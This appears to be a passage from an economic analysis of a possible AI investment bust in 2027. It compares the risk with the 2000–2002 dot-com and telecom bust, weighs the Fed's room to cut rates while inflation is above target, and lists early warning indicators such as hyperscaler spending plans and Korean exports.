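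Fitch's world growth rate of less than 1 percent is hard to compare with the IMF's baseline of 3.4 percent for 2027. Fitch's regional figures imply that world growth would fall by perhaps 1.5 points, so Fitch probably started from a lower baseline. Forecasters who weight countries by market exchange rates get lower world growth than the IMF, which gives more weight to fast-growing poorer countries.

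The IMF's worst case for the world rose from 0.4 percent to 1.3 points in a year. Part of the increase comes from a harsher assumption, since the first scenario was a moderate correction and the second is a crash. In January 2026 the IMF had already warned that losses would grow if technology investment also fell sharply. The OECD's 0.7 points is the least useful figure for judging the effect of AI, because some of it comes from energy. The IMF estimates that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has taken about 0.3 points off world growth in 2026, after accounting for the other supplies countries found. A similar loss in 2027 would account for nearly half of the OECD's total.

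### The dot-com and telecom bust

The IMF found in January 2026 that US investment in information technology was at its highest share of the economy since 2001, according to The Financial News (2026). When the earlier boom in internet companies and telecom networks ended, the S&P 500 fell 49 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, and business investment fell by about 9 percent, after inflation, between 2000 and 2002.

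The recession was short and shallow, lasting from March to November 2001. GDP still grew by about 1 percent that year, down from about 4 percent in 2000. But unemployment kept rising long after the recession ended, from 3.9 percent in late 2000 to 6.3 percent in mid-2003. Matthew Klein of The Overshoot calls the bust "a catastrophe for U.S. business investment and employment" but notes that the fiber-optic network built during the boom is still in use.

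The Fed cut its policy rate from 6.5 percent to 1.75 percent during 2001 and to 1 percent by mid-2003. Cheap mortgages kept home building going, which is one reason the 2001 recession was mild. Tax cuts helped too, but federal receipts fell from $2.03 trillion in fiscal 2000 to $1.78 trillion in fiscal 2003, partly because of those cuts and partly because capital gains had collapsed.

| | Around 2000 | Late 2026 |
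|---|---|---|
| Size | Previous peak in technology investment | About 5% of GDP, by Fitch's estimate |
| Who paid | Many new telecom companies, with borrowed money | Mostly very profitable companies, with growing debt |
| Use of capacity | Much of the fiber lay unused for years | Cloud companies are short of computing power |
| Life of the main asset | Fiber lasts for decades | Servers last about six years |
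| Policy rate before the bust | 6.5% | 3.75–4% |
| Core inflation | About 2% | About 3.5% |

The size of the investment is not reassuring. Fitch's 5 percent is a percentage point higher than before the pandemic, and Fitch estimates that US shares are worth about 200 percent of GDP, a postwar record. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, the IMF's managing director, Georgieva (2026), expects AI investment to exceed what companies spent on building the internet.

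Financing looks better than in 2000, though it is getting worse. According to The Nightly's *AI bubble or boom on the radar for economists*, the IMF thinks shares are less overvalued than before the 2001 bust because companies have stronger earnings, but it warns that borrowing is becoming more common. Hyperscalers' share of new bonds from highly rated companies has risen from less than 1 percent to 10 percent in two years, by Georgieva's figures. The circular deals have a precedent in telecom equipment makers such as Lucent, which lent their customers money to buy equipment and lost much of that money when the customers failed.

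The strongest difference in AI's favor is that its capacity is heavily used. Telecom companies laid fiber years before anyone needed it, while AI companies are renting servers from competitors because they have run out of their own. But capacity may not be fully used in 2028, when much of what is now under construction will be ready. Perkins says that about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from 1 percent of their customers, most of them loss-making AI start-ups that depend on investors' money. If he is right, a bust would eliminate much of the demand along with the investment.

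Short asset lives would make the aftermath worse than in the 2000s. A bankrupt telecom company's fiber was as good in 2006 as in 2001, and whoever bought it cheaply could sell cheap internet access. AI chips lose value much faster. The OECD found that the computing power a dollar buys from the most advanced AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year, Yicai reports. At that pace, a three-year-old chip that cost $100 does work that a new chip could do for $30:

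value after t years = 100 ÷ 1.49^t

After six years the figure is about $9. This exaggerates the loss, because other data center costs have risen. The OECD estimates that the quality-adjusted cost of AI infrastructure as a whole has fallen only 20 percent since 2023. Old chips also stay valuable while new ones are scarce, but a bust would end that scarcity. The buildings, power plants and grid connections would last, but they make up a smaller part of the spending.

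### Cutting rates with inflation above target

The Fed had a high policy rate and low inflation in 2001, two advantages it doesn't have now. In Bloomberg's simulation, it makes three or four cuts, which would total about one percentage point if each were the usual size. Fitch assumes cuts of 3.25 points. From today's range, that would lower the policy rate to between 0.5 and 0.75 percent, leaving almost no room for further cuts.

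John Taylor's formula, discussed earlier in connection with interest rates, shows why inflation is such an obstacle. This example assumes a neutral rate of 1 percent after inflation and, in both cases, a bust that lowers inflation by half a percentage point and leaves the economy 2 percent below its potential.

| Illustrative starting point | Rate before the bust | Rate after the bust |
|---|---|---|
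| Inflation at 3.5% | 5.25% | 3.5% |
| Inflation at 2% | 3% | 1.25% |

The formula produces the same 1.75-point cut in each row. But in the first row the cut starts from 5.25 percent, well above the actual policy rate of about 3.9 percent. If the Fed followed the formula closely, it would cut its actual rate only to 3.5 percent, which would give the economy very little help.

The Fed would probably cut by more than that, because it can look past inflation that seems likely to fade. An AI bust would itself remove some of the pressure on prices. Smartphone prices rose at their fastest pace on record in October, according to Rugaber, and would probably fall if data centers stopped competing for memory chips. But the pressure from tariffs and the war would remain. Without a bust, the IMF doesn't expect US core inflation to return to 2 percent until mid-2028.

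A weaker dollar would make the Fed's decision harder. In the IMF's 2026 scenario, investors lose faith in American assets instead of buying dollars as they often do in a crisis. The dollar falls, so imports become more expensive while the economy is weakening. Foreign investors selling American bonds could also keep mortgage rates high after the Fed had cut rates, and home building then wouldn't support the economy as it did in 2001. But home building is already depressed, so it has less room to fall and more buyers waiting for cheaper loans.

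If the main problem were a panic among lenders, the Fed could respond with emergency loans while still fighting inflation. In March 2023 it set up an emergency lending program for banks and raised its policy rate in the same month. It could similarly lend against sound assets during an AI panic. Such loans can relieve a shortage of cash, but they can't make unprofitable data centers profitable.

Governments have less room to help than they had in 2001, when the US budget was in surplus. The OECD says the world economy has stayed strong partly "at the expense of buffers that are now wearing thin" (Xinhua, *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026*, 2026). The buffers it refers to are household savings, energy stocks and public finances.

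The timing of a bust could also cause trouble. The OECD expects the Fed to raise rates by a quarter point in December and again in early 2027, and to cut modestly only in 2028. A bust in early 2027, as Bloomberg assumes, would arrive just as those increases were starting to slow the economy. Traders reduced their bets on a December rise after the number of jobs in the United States unexpectedly fell by 6,000 in November, 财联社 reported on December 4.

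### The case for a mild slowdown, or none

The official forecasts don't include a bust in AI investment. The OECD expects the US economy to grow 2.4 percent in 2027, up from its September forecast. The largest AI companies still plan to increase their spending, and they can pay for much of it themselves. Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at Moody's Ratings, says the big hyperscalers entered this cycle with plenty of cash, which makes it less likely that lenders could force them to stop.

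Better technology could also replace investment as a source of growth. Georgieva thinks AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. The OECD expects it to add 0.2 to 0.6 points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. Half a point is close to what AI investment has been adding to US growth, which Federal Reserve staff put at 0.56 points after subtracting imports. If productivity picked up while investment leveled off, growth might hardly change.

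The two may not coincide. The OECD found that fewer than 10 percent of people use AI every day at work, and most companies that have adopted it haven't reorganized their business around it. Georgieva expects some turbulence even if the benefits eventually arrive, because people expect too much too soon and may give up when they don't get it.

In another of the IMF's 2026 scenarios, AI works as promised but chip makers can't keep up with demand. Inflation and interest rates rise, growth slows for a while, and the productivity gains come later. Higher rates would hurt borrowers, but the shortages would spread investment over more years and make companies less likely to build far too much at once.

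Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, expects AI investment to slow in 2027, then fall in 2028 and drag GDP down, according to *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026). The firm expects the S&P 500 to end 2027 about 17 percent below its peak of early October 2026. If spending falls by 2.7 cents for each dollar of lost stock wealth, a drop of that size would lower spending by about 0.8 percent of GDP, spread over more than a year. That and a 0.3-point loss from lower investment would together cause a clear slowdown, but probably not a deep recession.

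The Wall Street Journal reported in November that many believe a large contraction in AI investment "could cripple economic growth" even without a crash (quoted in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy*, 2026). National accounts don't support this for the direct effect in the United States, though they support it much better for Taiwan. For the US economy to be crippled, most of the damage would have to come through share prices, lenders or business confidence. The case for a mild slowdown therefore depends on these staying fairly stable, and they are what economists predict worst.

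### What would show a turn early

Most of these signs should appear well before a fall in AI investment is visible in GDP.

| Sign | What would be worrying | Recent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Spending plans of the largest companies | Lower or vaguer plans for 2027 | Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all expect to keep investing heavily |
| South Korean exports | A sharp slowdown | Up more than 80% in the year to September |
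| Cost of insuring large AI companies' debt | Rising faster than for similar companies | Already higher than for other highly rated borrowers |
| Finance for smaller AI companies | New bonds or share sales fail | Some smaller cloud companies pay up to 15% interest; two Australian data center companies have suspended share sales |
| Data center construction starts | Several weak months in a row | $2.7 billion in July, compared with an average of $12 billion a month |
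| AI revenue from outside the industry | Its share of the total stays flat | Little improvement, according to TS Lombard |

Companies' spending plans are the most direct evidence, and the next are due with annual results early in 2027. But signed contracts make these plans slow to change, so a company may keep spending for a year after its managers lose enthusiasm. Smaller borrowers will probably run into trouble first, because they can't fall back on profits from advertising or online shopping. Korean export figures are useful because the country publishes them within days of the end of each month. Higher memory chip prices have inflated the total value, so export volumes are worth watching too.

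Perkins also watches company accounts. Companies don't record a data center as an expense until it opens, so the costs of the 2025 and 2026 building boom have yet to appear on many income statements. He thinks the industry's reported finances could look very different within 12 months. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public, OpenAI not before 2027, and their filings should show how much of their revenue comes from customers who pay out of their own profits.

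Share prices are the quickest signal of a fall in AI investment, but a poor one on their own. Technology shares lost trillions of dollars in a week in November and then recovered part of the loss, with no sign that anyone had canceled a data center.

Import-adjusted estimates could misleadingly show AI's contribution to growth jumping in the first quarter of a bust. If companies stopped ordering servers but kept installing the ones they had in storage, imports would fall before investment did. The estimates leave out inventories, so they would not subtract the servers taken from storage.
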